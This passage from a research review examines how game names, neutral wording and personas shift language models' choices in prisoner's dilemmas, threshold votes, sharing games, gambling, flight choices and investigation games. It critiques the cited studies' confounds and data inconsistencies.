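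A player that chooses by the rewards should switch words when the rewards for "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. If it chose "defect" in 10% of standard games, it should choose "defect" in about 90% of swapped games. Ong ran every version 20 times on GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, with and without asking the model to reason first, and recorded the opening move of a repeated game. One prompt called the game an iterated prisoner's dilemma, and another removed that name. A third used the letters X and Y for the actions and dollars for the penalties.

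The table shows the percentage choosing "defect", or Y in the neutral version, with standard rewards and then with swapped rewards.

| Model | Game named | Name removed | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0 → 0 | 0 → 35 | 5 → 100 |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0 → 0 | 0 → 70 | 25 → 70 |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 0 → 0 | 10 → 15 | 11 → 75 |
| Mistral-Nemo, answering directly | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 90 |

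When the prompt named the game, both models always chose "cooperate", whatever the consequences of that action. With neutral wording, both mostly chose based on the consequences, usually picking the action that was better for the pair. That choice can also be sensible for a self-interested player in a repeated game. The models could evidently use the payoffs, but the familiar wording kept them from doing so. The neutral version also replaced prison with money and called the game a "competition", so the action names may not account for the whole difference.

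The models' written reasoning supports the idea that they recalled a stock answer. In the named game, both models cited tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. When Ong removed the name, GPT-4o still recognized the game. In the reasoning Ong quotes, it got part of the swapped matrix wrong, stating that a lone defector goes free.

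Ong suggests that reasoning may strengthen such assumptions, because GPT-4o switched words in 35% of runs when it reasoned first and 70% when it answered directly. With 20 runs per condition, the 95% interval for that difference is about 6 to 64 percentage points. Under neutral wording, GPT-4o switched more often when it reasoned first (100% against 70%). Ong did not test any dedicated reasoning models.

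A player could choose "cooperate" in both games and still be using the payoffs if it wants to match the other player, like the student who dislikes getting ahead, and expects the other player to choose whichever action is called "cooperate". In the standard game, it expects the helpful action and returns it. In the swapped game, "cooperate" names the harmful action, so the player expects harm and chooses the same action to protect itself. The quoted reasoning makes this unlikely for these models, but their choices alone don't rule it out.

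### A vote that depends on what others do

In Wang and Zhang's threshold vote, choosing B is fatal if too few others choose it. All eight model families chose B more often when the text was about majorities than when it guaranteed A's safety. The difference was 90 percentage points for Claude, 89 for Llama, 72 for Qwen, 67 for Gemini, 65 for GPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 47 for GLM and 18 for Grok. These figures pool several models per family, with five runs each. The family totals don't match the published list of models. For example, the 14 DeepSeek models should have given 70 responses per text, but the results contain only 30.

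A voter who only wants to survive has no reason to choose B, and nobody dies if everyone chooses A, so this game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Choosing B helps only when other people have chosen it and need more votes to reach the threshold. A voter who cares about others therefore has to estimate how many of them will choose B.

Wang and Zhang interpret a preference for A as putting individual safety ahead of collective welfare. But a model concerned for the group would also choose A if it expected everyone else to, because everyone survives when all choose A. The text that guarantees A's safety makes a large vote for A seem likely. The other text ends its rules by saying that everyone survives if a majority chooses B, which may make B look like the choice people will settle on. The large gaps could come from different expectations about how others will vote, the explicit guarantee, or a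 failure to work out that the rules are almost the same.

Wang and Zhang also proposed that framing has a stronger effect on models that can't communicate. All their models answered in isolation, so the experiment had no communicating models to compare them with.

### Telling the explanations apart

A model whose choices change with the setting may be ignoring the payoffs and responding to familiar words. Or it may be using the payoffs but expecting the other player to act differently. A third possibility, from the human experiments, is that the setting changes the player's aims. Three tests can distinguish these explanations.

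| Test | Ignores the payoffs | Expects different behavior | Has different aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the payoffs behind the action names | Keeps choosing the same name | Usually switches names | Switches names |
| State what the other player has done | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap remains |
| Play one round with the instruction to maximize one's own points | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap disappears |

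The second test adapts the Stockholm experiment in which the second student knew the first student's move before choosing. Telling the model how often the other player cooperates would serve a similar purpose. Abels and colleagues already gave their models the partner's rule. An experimenter could also ask the model to predict the other player's move. Ellingsen and colleagues avoided such questions because asking before the choice can influence it, and people asked afterward may adjust their answer to fit what they chose. With a language model, the experimenter can ask in a separate conversation, though the prediction then comes from a different run than the choice.

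The third test relies on cooperation never being more profitable than defection in a single prisoner's dilemma, whatever a player expects the other to do. It only works if the model follows the instruction, and some models don't. It would also fail in a repeated game, where a self-interested player has good reason to consider how the other will react.

Robinson and Burden used a single round, but they stated no payoffs and gave no objective, so their results fit all three explanations. The repeated games of Großmann and colleagues and of Kořínek and Štekerová also don't show which explanation is right, and neither does the threshold vote. Ong's experiment is the best evidence that a model can disregard a stated payoff matrix, at least when the prompt names a famous game.

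His test would be stricter if he described a single round and asked the model to minimize the two players' combined years in prison. "Cooperate" would then be the right answer with standard rewards and "defect" with swapped rewards, whatever the other prisoner did. A model that understood the instruction and still chose "cooperate" in both versions would be responding to the word rather than the rewards.

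## Personas in games, gambles and chess

A persona describes the player, unlike the settings in the previous section, which describe the game. It can therefore change a choice even when nobody else is involved. Some personas include a goal, such as preserving wealth. Others include a trait, such as a taste for risk, that makes some choices more in character than others. A bare identity, such as "You are a consumer", doesn't explicitly include a goal or a trait.

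The difference between a goal and a trait or identity matters because a goal is an instruction about what to pursue, so a model that follows it may only be doing what it was told. If a trait or identity led a model to give up points it had been told to collect, that would be better evidence that a persona can outweigh the rewards.

### Four roles and a payoff table

Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested personas against visible payoffs in the four-player game described in the first section, where players don't see each other's choices. The green actions are producing cleanly rather than polluting, regulating industry rather than leaving it unregulated, campaigning rather than staying quiet, and buying green products rather than cheap ones.

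They wrote payoff tables for 53 scenarios. In the 41 green scenarios, it is a Nash equilibrium for all four players to take the green action, but not for all four to take the alternative. The reverse is true in the other 12, which they call tragedy scenarios after the "tragedy of the commons". In one of these, a debt crisis, the industrialist scores more by polluting (9.5 to 15 points) than by producing cleanly (−0.5 to 3), whatever the other players do.

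The models played every scenario with and without personas. In half the conditions, the prompt listed the payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions, and in the other half, the models had to infer the incentives from the story. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two versions of Qwen2.5 each played all four roles, five times per condition, at a temperature of 0.2. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a Nash equilibrium.

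| Scenarios | Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy | Qwen 7B | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| Tragedy | Qwen 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Tragedy | Llama 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tragedy | Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | Qwen 7B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Green | Qwen 32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
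| Green | Llama 8B | 100 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Green | Mistral 7B | 100 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |

When the models had personas, the tragedy games almost never ended in equilibrium, even if the models could see every payoff. The Qwen models reached equilibrium in 65% and 90% of these games when they could see the payoffs and had no persona. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress behavior that follows the payoffs.

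That conclusion fits only the Qwen models. Llama and Mistral never reached equilibrium in a tragedy game, with or without a persona, so the persona can't have been the only obstacle. If four players each chose by coin toss, all four would pick the selfish action in 1 of 16 games, or about 6%. A rate of zero suggests that at least one role kept choosing the green action.

In the green scenarios, showing the payoffs lowered Qwen 32B's equilibrium rate from 96.1% to 16.6% in games without personas. The paper's introduction attributes this drop to both removing the personas and showing the payoffs, but neither figure comes from games with personas. When the payoffs were visible in both conditions, removing the persona lowered the rate by 58 points, from 74.6% to 16.6%.

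This drop would be surprising if Qwen 32B followed the payoffs once it had no persona, because no player in a green scenario gains by being the only one to abandon the green outcome. A player might still abandon it if it expected the others to do so. Or the model might associate strategic games with selfish play. It would then score well in the tragedy scenarios and badly in the green ones without making much use of either payoff table. Ong's models made a similar mistake when they kept choosing "cooperate" after its consequences had changed.

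### What replaced the persona

Removing the persona also changed the instructions. The replacement text begins "You are a player in a strategic game" and describes both actions as "a best response to others' expected actions (Nash equilibrium)", so it names the outcome that Manoranjan and Gaikwad measured. Hiding the payoffs changed the instructions too, because, according to their appendix, agents who saw the payoffs were also told to identify a Nash equilibrium.

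The personas gave each role motives as well as an identity, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The industrialist prefers "profitability and flexibility", and the activist organizes pressure for "ambitious climate action". The citizen's persona includes the claim that green products lead to cleaner communities, a benefit that the payoff table may not count in the same way.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried several versions of the personas. One kept the character and added "Primary objective: maximize your numerical payoff from the matrix". Comparing this version with a prompt that had the same objective but no character would nearly isolate the effect of the identity. They instead report the number of distinct outcomes across all the versions, which averaged 2.2 to 2.4 per scenario. Repeating one version might also produce more than one outcome, so this count needs a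 baseline from repeated runs of the same version.

The answer format may have made the payoffs harder to use. The models had to give their action first and then a short explanation, all within 256 tokens, so it would have been difficult to work through a 16-row table before choosing.

### How four players magnify a small change

A game counts as an equilibrium only if all four players' actions fit together, so small changes in individual choices can have a large effect on the result. If each player independently takes the equilibrium action 90% of the time, the group reaches that equilibrium in 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of games.

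The same calculation in reverse roughly estimates how much individual choices changed. If the four players behaved alike, Qwen 32B's rates of 74.6% and 16.6% in the green scenarios would correspond to individual rates of 93% and 64%. The 58-point drop between games would then come from a 29-point drop per player.

Players with different roles probably behave differently. If the activist always campaigned despite losing points, while the other three always chose the highest-scoring action, the equilibrium rate would be 0%, even though three quarters of the choices followed the payoffs. The near-zero rates in the tragedy games could therefore come from players in just one or two roles who ignore the payoffs.

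A breakdown of the tragedy games supports this reading. When the models had personas but no payoff table, all four players took the green action in 28% to 58% of games, depending on the model, but this never happened when the payoffs were visible. Some players must have changed their actions in response to the payoffs, even though the equilibrium rate stayed at or near zero.

The paper's breakdown for games without personas and with visible payoffs lists 133 all-green outcomes for Mistral but only 103 equilibria. All 133 came from green scenarios, where an all-green outcome is an equilibrium by definition, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.

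The breakdown also lists no games in which all four players took the selfish action, although Qwen 32B reached equilibrium in 54 of its 60 tragedy games. The main text describes a shift to the tragedy outcome, but the accompanying test labels every equilibrium in a tragedy scenario as a tragedy. The models may have reached other equilibria, or the classification may contain an error. Reporting how often each role took each action would answer most of these questions.

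### Gamblers with different goals

Goals are even more prominent in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026). GPT-4.1 played simulated slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. In each of up to 50 rounds, it could bet any amount or stop. A winning bet paid back double. One machine paid out half the time, another paid out 35% of the time, and a third paid out more often after losses.

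| Persona | Starting balance | Stated goal | Average rounds per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 |

Dubedy ran 150 sessions per persona, and every session with the middle-income or poor persona was longer than the longest session with the rich one. Judging by the sample sizes, the rich persona placed only 16 bets in total and usually stopped immediately. The poor persona bet less than the middle-income one on average ($6.74 against $22.48), but a larger share of its starting balance (13.5% against 4.5%).

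Dubedy argues that the model reproduced prospect theory without being told to, and that the poor persona seeks risk because it behaves like someone facing losses. However, the prompt gave the poor persona $50 and did not describe a loss from a higher amount. The model was also told to take risks as the poor persona and to avoid them as the rich one. Bets on the first machine break even on average and bets on the second lose 30 cents per dollar, so stopping immediately is a sensible way to preserve wealth on either machine.

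Dubedy correctly replies that the prompts don't specify sessions 34 times as long or how often to take risks, but a goal can strongly affect behavior without specifying every detail. The starting balances also differ by a factor of 200, which Dubedy lists as a limitation. A player with $50 can run out of money much sooner than one with $10,000, so even the reward structure isn't quite the same.

A better test would give every persona the same balance and combine each identity with each goal. If a rich persona told to take calculated risks played as long as a poor persona given the same instruction, the identity would have little effect on the result.

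The machines seem to have mattered less than the personas. The poor persona played longest and the rich persona shortest on all three machines. On average, the model rated the 50% machine's fairness at 60 out of 100 and the 35% machine's at 54, so its ratings only weakly reflected the difference in the odds.

### Twenty characters playing Split or Steal

In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first section, with "split" for cooperating and "steal" for defecting. Four small open models played 15 rounds in European Portuguese against GPT-4.1 mini, whose prompt stayed the same. Both players had a turn to speak before each decision.

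The models played 20 characters, each with a name, an age and a short background. Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Leon and colleagues grouped the characters by personality and found that prosocial and principled characters cooperated most consistently, while analytical characters were more likely to exploit their partners.

The personality groups mix traits with goals. One character refuses to exploit anyone "even at personal cost", and another is "always profit focused". The analytical group contains only two characters, one emotionally detached and the other fond of risk. A difference between this group and the rest could easily depend on how Leon and colleagues wrote those two descriptions.

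The experiment also does not show whether having a persona raised or lowered cooperation overall. Its 160 sessions correspond to 20 characters times four models times two temperature settings, which leaves no sessions without a persona. The choice of model also mattered, since Phi4 and Ministral cooperated consistently at both temperatures while the two Gemma models varied more.

The conversation also makes the result harder to interpret. A friendly character's messages might lead GPT-4.1 mini to split, which would make splitting more attractive in later rounds. Some of the difference between characters may therefore come from GPT-4.1 mini's behavior. Having every character play against the same preset sequence of moves would remove this influence.

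### Biographies in a sharing game

Many simulations use personas that give a person's background without telling the model what to value. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), tested such biographies in a version of the dictator game. The model offers another player a share of a pot of money, then keeps the rest if the player accepts or the whole pot if the player refuses. Offering nothing therefore earns the model the most money.

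Most of the models offered close to half when they played without a persona, while Gemma 3 offered nothing. For some models, the offer depended on whether they were advising a player or playing themselves. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% of the pot when it advised "Player A", but offered about 45% when it was told to be Player A. Mistral Small 3.2 went from about 6% to 51%. The payoffs were the same in both roles, but an adviser may assume that the client wants money, while a player has to choose a goal, so even a role as minimal as "Player A" can change the implied goal.

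Cook and colleagues took 60 personas from a set of fictional profiles that matches the US population. One describes Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary with "Southern charm" who is good at managing an office. They collected about 25,000 offers from each of seven language models and fitted a statistical model that included each persona and its position in the prompt. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in offers that the statistical model explained. Like eta squared, R² depends on how different the personas are.

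R² was 65% for Gemma 3 but 1% to 6% for the other six models. Gemma 3 made more selfish offers when its persona had studied business, education, science or engineering. Moving the persona between the system prompt and the user's message also changed its average offer by 18.5% of the pot. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant, its offer of 45% was close to an even split, but the character shaped its explanation, which cited a professional commitment to "fairness and balance".

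A low R² shows that the 60 personas led to similar offers, but adding a persona may still have had an effect. If every biography raised a model's offer from 10% to 50%, having a biography would have a large effect, but the differences between biographies would explain none of the variation among the offers. Gemma 3's offers, for example, rose above zero when it had a persona. Measuring the effect of a persona requires a comparison with the same prompt without one.

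### Changing the story or the model's internal activity

Cook and colleagues found that changing the story made models choose more selfishly than adding a biography did. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader gets the full market price, so the best discount is zero, just as the best offer in the sharing game is zero. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount, and other models also moved towards the selfish choice.

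The payoffs match, but the story changes what a reasonable person might want. People don't usually feel obliged to share their assets with a bank, and a trader's job is to make money. The original game describes a pot that two people must divide, which makes fairness more relevant. Cook and colleagues also arrived at their stories by "substantial trial and error", so these stories may have a larger effect than a typical rewrite.

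The other successful method was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". They recorded the difference in internal activity and added a multiple of it to the model's activity during play. Steering towards "rational" moved offers towards zero, and steering towards "fair" moved them towards half. With enough steering, even Gemma 3 made more equal offers.

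The internal steering signal came from prompts about currency trading but also worked in the sharing game, which is good evidence that it captured more than the details of one story. But the comparison with personas is uneven, because the signal comes from two prompts that state opposite values, whereas Kayla's biography contains no instruction about money. A fairer comparison would put "You are a fair and equitable agent" into the prompt as a persona and measure how far that moved the offers.

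Cook and colleagues also fitted a utility function, much as Abels and colleagues did, but only to choices made without personas, so the estimates can't show what a biography changed.

The same kind of biography was also tested in a job search, where a model receives a wage offer each day and either accepts it permanently or keeps looking. Here the prompt stated an objective, to maximize lifetime income. Personas explained at most 6% of the variation, and Gemma 3's figure fell to 1%. This is consistent with a clear objective reducing the persona's influence. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and changes in wages and unemployment benefits may account for most of the variation in the job search.

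### "You are a consumer"

Even an identity with no biography can change a model's choice. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2026) asked Gemma 4 12B to choose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. He read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so none of the differences below come from random sampling. The last column gives the change in log-odds.

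| Addition to the prompt | Probability of choosing the cheaper flight | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.915 | |
| Five blank lines after the question | 0.593 | −2.0 |
| "You are a consumer." | 0.562 | −2.1 |
| A budget-conscious consumer who compares prices | Over 0.999999 | +13.1 |

The persona "You are a consumer" turned a strong preference into an almost even choice, although it gives no reason to value time more or money less. Five blank lines had nearly the same effect, and when Mohammadi varied the number of blank lines, the probability ranged from 0.469 to 0.967. The result with the persona falls within that range, so the persona's effect may have little to do with the meaning of "consumer". A control with an unrelated sentence in the same position would help test this.

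The budget-conscious persona shifted the log-odds about six times as far, which is unsurprising because it describes a trait and a habit that both favour the cheaper flight. It also makes the task clearer, because without a persona the prompt gives no value for an hour of travel, so neither flight is objectively better.

Mohammadi also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the answer. He replaced every word with a placeholder, restored the words in many different orders, and averaged how far the answer moved when each one returned. Excluding the persona's own share, the flights' prices and travel times accounted for 21% of the influence without a persona, 34% with the plain "consumer" persona and 46% with the budget-conscious one. Their share rose with the "consumer" persona even though the model became almost undecided.

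The sentence "You are a consumer" received about 1% of the credit for the whole prompt. That figure understates the sentence's importance, because a persona can change the answer by changing how the model uses the prices. In all four models Mohammadi tested, the median share of credit for prices and times across 16 flight questions was higher with each of the three personas than without one.

The drop from 0.915 to 0.562 comes from one model and one question, and an added word can have different effects depending on how the question is phrased. Mohammadi added "only" before the $200 price in 1,024 rewordings of the question and tested them on another model, Muse Glimmer. The word made the model more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and it made no difference in the other 248. "You are a consumer" would need a similar test before anyone could say that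 it generally makes a model less sensitive to price.

### Traits that affect unrelated choices

A trait can also affect decisions that the experimenter did not want to change. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona's attitude to risk changed the colours it preferred. They compared a model's answers for a persona who likes risk with those for one who avoids it. For example, the model chose between a vivid orange phone case and a dull grey one with the same price and fit.

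With two options, their measure is

sensitivity = |P(orange | likes risk) − P(orange | avoids risk)|,

where each P is the probability of choosing orange. A value of zero means that the attitude to risk made no difference. Ren and colleagues counted a choice as affected if the value exceeded 0.15. They calculated it from exact probabilities and took account of the order and labels of the options.

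If the prompt says nothing about colour, a model might reasonably guess that a risk-taker prefers brighter things. The researchers therefore added a statement about colour to some prompts. When the statement gave a definite preference, such as muted finishes, the attitude to risk affected the colour choice in at most 3.6% of 477 test cases. When the statement said the person had no consistent preference, the attitude to risk affected the choice in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap.

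Someone with no colour preference still has to take one of the phone cases, and either will do, so the colour choice isn't necessarily a mistake. But a researcher measuring the effect of risk attitudes needs the colour choice to be independent of them. The models also reported correctly that the person had no colour preference, so asking them to repeat the persona would not have revealed the problem.

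A persona's patience influenced its choices between sounds and between page layouts, as well as choices involving risk and colour. The size of the effect varied considerably between models. When the options were red and blue of equal intensity, OLMo 2 32B and Qwen3 32B showed almost no effect, while Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 2 27B were affected in more than four fifths of the questions.

In simulated investment decisions, Ren and colleagues added colour labels to the brochures of two funds without changing the funds' possible returns. The labels changed the estimated effect of the risk persona by 25.5 percentage points, although the prompt said that the investor had no colour preference. An experimenter who always gave the risky fund a bright brochure might therefore greatly overestimate the effect of a taste for risk.

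Ren and colleagues also tested where the influence came from by blocking part of the models' attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its prompt. When a model couldn't attend to the risk description while considering the colours, the unwanted effect fell by 72% to 88%. This is causal evidence, unlike the readable traces in FRAGILE. The intervention also weakened the persona's intended effect on risky decisions, so it isn't a simple remedy.

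### Chess as a test of character against reward

Most of these experiments leave some room for interpretation about what counts as a good choice. The sharing game has no rule about whether to value money or fairness, and the flight question doesn't give time a monetary value. Chess leaves less room for interpretation because its rules define winning, drawing and losing. Chess engines, programs that analyse positions far more deeply than people can, can also estimate the value of each possible move.

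An experimenter could show a model the same positions with different personas and measure what each character costs:

cost = V(best move) − V(chosen move),

where V is the engine's estimate of the player's expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If the best move is worth 0.60 and the model picks one worth 0.45, the cost is 0.15. Because even a model without a persona will make mistakes, the persona's effect is the increase over its average cost without one.

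The wording of the persona would need the same care as in the other experiments.

| Persona | Type | Effect of playing in character |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a sailor" | Identity | None that follows from the rules |
| "You enjoy attacking play" | Trait | Harmless when an attacking move is as good as any other, costly when it is worse |
| "You are a beginner" | Identity that implies a skill level | A convincing performance requires weaker moves |
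| "Try to reach a draw" | Goal | Can require passing up a winning move |

Every prompt except the last could also include the instruction "Choose the move that gives you the best expected score". If the attacking player then chose attacking moves only when several moves were about equally good, the persona would just be breaking ties. If it still attacked when a quiet move was clearly better, the persona would have outweighed the stated objective.

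Results from the beginner persona are harder to interpret, because a model that plays badly may be following the persona correctly, even though the prompt also asks for the best move. The sailor persona would therefore be a better test of whether identity alone can interfere with play. A sentence of the same length about an unrelated subject would show how much of any change came from the extra text.

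The positions should include some where the best move is obvious and others where it is difficult to find. If a model can't find the best move without a persona, the experiment can't show that the persona made it abandon that move. The experimenter would also have to count illegal moves separately, since the engine can't evaluate them.

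## Multi-step tasks with one structure and several stories

In the sharing game, a new story changed some models' choices more than a biography did. Wang and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale by combining three stories with ten personas. Their tasks have many steps, so a frame can affect how a model works through a task as well as its final decision.

### Three investigations with the same plan

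The four stages on the tropical island are identifying the type of disease, the specific disease, its source and the right treatment. The IT engineer looks for the type of fault, the exact fault, its root cause and the fix. The detective looks for the type of crime, the suspect, the location and the method. Moving between the six locations works the same way in all three games, but reading, talking and testing take a different form in each.

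| | Disease | IT fault | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Books and posters | Logs and manuals | Documents and evidence |
| Talk | People on the island | Users and experts | Witnesses and suspects |
| Test | Test objects | Run diagnostics | Check alibis |
| Characters | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Documents | 12 | 12 | 15 |

The ten personas are learning styles, and some suggest a particular action. The sociable persona learns through conversation, and the hands-on one prefers testing. The methodical persona and the one that finds dense text difficult both read carefully. The other six are quick and intuitive, confident, focused on the big picture, keen to cover every source, keen to verify, or inclined to guess first and test later.

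Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B each played three games with seven scenarios per game. They played each scenario three times with each of ten personas, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

### The story's share and the persona's share

The table shows the average percentage of actions that each model spent on reading, talking and testing. Moving accounts for the rest.

| Action | Model | Disease | IT fault | Theft |
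|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Llama 3.1 | 21 | 52 | 36 |
| Read | GPT-4o | 24 | 58 | 39 |
| Read | GPT-OSS | 27 | 63 | 46 |
| Talk | Llama 3.1 | 39 | 8 | 21 |
| Talk | GPT-4o | 29 | 6 | 18 |
| Talk | GPT-OSS | 30 | 6 | 14 |
| Test | Llama 3.1 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Test | GPT-4o | 6 | 7 | 19 |
| Test | GPT-OSS | 3 | 4 | 14 |

All three models talked most in the disease game, read most in the IT game and tested most in the theft game. Wang and colleagues call these tendencies narrative priors and suggest that the models learned them from text in which doctors consult people, engineers read documentation and detectives examine evidence. This explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the pattern of the models' actions rather than from the training data.

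For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance (eta squared) as the persona. The persona explained more than the story only for the fourth action, moving, in Llama 3.1 (25% versus 21%).

The persona still mattered a great deal within a single game, where success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. In the IT game, the persona explained up to 64% of the variance on average. This is consistent with the overall result because a comparison within one game leaves out the differences between stories. If the story accounts for 80% of the total variance, a persona that explains 64% of the remaining 20% accounts for only about 13% of the total.

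Wang and colleagues also described each session with 16 measures of behavior and trained a classifier to identify the game from them. It was right at least 99.7% of the time, even after they removed the four action shares. They take this as evidence that the story affects more than the choice of actions. However, two of the remaining measures are the shares of talking and testing among all information-gathering actions, so the classifier still had much of the information in the removed measures. Another is the fraction of available characters the model met, which can reveal the game by itself because, for example, a model can meet exactly 60% of five characters but not of seven.

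### A score for how well a persona carries over

A persona that makes a model more talkative than usual in every game has a consistent effect, even if the amount of talking varies with the story. The consistency index measures this in three steps. The first is to average each of the 16 measures over a persona's sessions in one game. The second is to convert each average b into a standard score,

z = (b − μ)/σ,

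where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that measure in the same game. If models in one game spend 20% of their actions talking on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a persona at 30% scores +2. Standardizing within each game removes the overall effect of its story. The last step is to correlate the persona's 16 scores in one game with its 16 scores in another, and average the results for the three pairs of games:

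consistency = (r(disease, IT) + r(disease, theft) + r(IT, theft))/3.

A score of 1 means the persona changed behavior in the same way in every game, and a score near 0 means there was no common pattern. Wang and colleagues shuffled the persona labels 1,000 times to see what scores chance alone would produce, and 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded 0.33.

The sociable persona had the highest average score, with 0.80 in Llama 3.1, 0.22 in GPT-4o and 0.29 in GPT-OSS. None of the ten personas reached 0.33 in GPT-4o. The scores also depended heavily on the model. For example, the confident persona scored 0.73 in Llama 3.1 and −0.15 in GPT-OSS.

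A second test used a classifier trained to recognize the personas in one game and applied it to another. It was right 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When trained on the IT game, where models rarely talk, the classifier labelled 97% of the sessions in the disease game as the sociable persona. The low accuracy is therefore partly due to the overall shift in behavior between stories, which the consistency index removes.

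### Persona words that name an action

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in consistency to what they call behavioral anchors. In their account, "prefers learning through conversation" carries over between games because talking is an available action in all of them, whereas "focuses on overall concepts" doesn't correspond to any action.

Their statistical evidence for this is partly circular. They count a measure as an anchor if the persona's standard score is more than 0.3 from zero in the same direction in all three games. The number of anchors explained 65% of the variance in the consistency index, but a persona with many anchors will tend to have a high index by construction. The number of action words in a persona's description doesn't have this problem, and it did not significantly predict how well a classifier recognized the persona in a new game. The quick, intuitive persona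 has no action words and the second-highest consistency, while the persona that covers every source has four action words and ranks ninth.

The better evidence comes from an experiment that used a reworded version of the sociable persona without its action words. "Conversation and discussion" became "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". GPT-4o played 63 sessions with each version.

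| Pair of games | Correlation, original persona | Correlation, rewritten persona |
|---|---|---|
| Disease and IT | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Disease and theft | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| IT and theft | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Average (consistency index) | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a 95% drop, but the original score of 0.22 was already below the chance threshold of 0.33. Nearly all the change came from one pair of games, and the 95% interval for the drop is 0.04 to 0.38. The standard scores for talking are more convincing because they fell in every game: from 0.31 to 0.12 in the disease game, 0.88 to 0.34 in the IT game and 0.72 to 0.15 in the theft game.

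Besides changing the action words, the rewrite made the persona much harder to understand, so the model may have had trouble working out what the persona would do. A plainly worded version, such as "values other people's views", would separate the effect of the action words from the effect of the difficult wording. The rewrite also replaced the original persona's reminder at each stage to "start with conversations to get oriented", which is close to an explicit order. The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that a model talks more when its prompt clearly recommends conversation.

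A second rewrite, of the persona that covers every source, lowered its consistency from 0.86 to 0.37. The 0.86 does not match the paper's table of GPT-4o scores, which lists the same persona at zero, so the two figures must come from different sessions or calculations.

### A kitchen, a quota and a set of codes

Wang and colleagues built a fourth game, in which a kitchen inspector investigates a problem with a dish, to test whether they could predict a story's effect. They predicted that the model would talk more than it had on average in the first three games, because text about cooking often describes people working together. GPT-4o spent 21.3% of its actions talking, compared with the earlier average of 17.7%. The prediction was correct but easy to meet, because the IT game lowers the average so much that even the theft game, at 18.3%, is also above it.

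Another experiment replaced the personas with orders to spend at least 60% of actions on reading, talking or testing. The orders raised the share of the required action in eight of nine cases. That share still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between games, so the stories also made a difference.

Telling GPT-4o to test more had no effect in the theft game. Wang and colleagues suggest that the detective story already had the model testing as much as it could, but it normally spent only 19% of its actions there on tests, and the quota was 60%. Another possible explanation is that the model ran out of tests, because it can use each one only once per stage. The paper gives the number of characters and documents in each game but not the number of tests. If some games offer fewer tests than others, the quota results reflect the number of tests as well as the story.

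Replacing the action names with codes also did not remove the story's effect. Talking increased in the disease game (see "Four ways a 'fixed' task can change"), and reading stayed at about 59% in the IT game. Testing rose from 18% to 32% in the theft game, though with seven sessions that increase could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the three games are really equivalent

The small differences in characters and documents explain little of the result. A model that picked at random from all the people and documents in a game would choose a person 36.8% of the time in the disease game (7 of 19 sources) and 29.4% in the IT game (5 of 17), a difference of 7.4 points. When GPT-4o either talked to a person or read a document, it chose to talk about 55% of the time in the disease game and 10% in the IT game, a difference of 45 points.

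The usefulness of the sources is harder to rule out as an explanation, because reading them correlated with success in the IT game for all three models (r = 0.32 to 0.35).

For the other two games, Wang and colleagues argue that the models' habits hurt their performance. In the disease game, the correlation between talking and success was −0.29 for GPT-4o and −0.13 for GPT-OSS, but 0.18 for Llama 3.1. In the theft game, the correlation between testing and success was −0.25 for GPT-OSS and −0.14 for Llama 3.1, but 0.04 for GPT-4o. These correlations are weak, and the strongest, −0.29, corresponds to about 8% of the variance in success.

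Talking more and succeeding less may be correlated even if talking doesn't lower success. A model may question more people because it can't find the answer. A persona may also make the model talk more and lower its success for a separate reason, for example by making it settle on an answer too early. The quota experiment is a better test because the experimenter decides how much the model talks. Comparing success rates under a high quota and a low one would show whether talking less helps.

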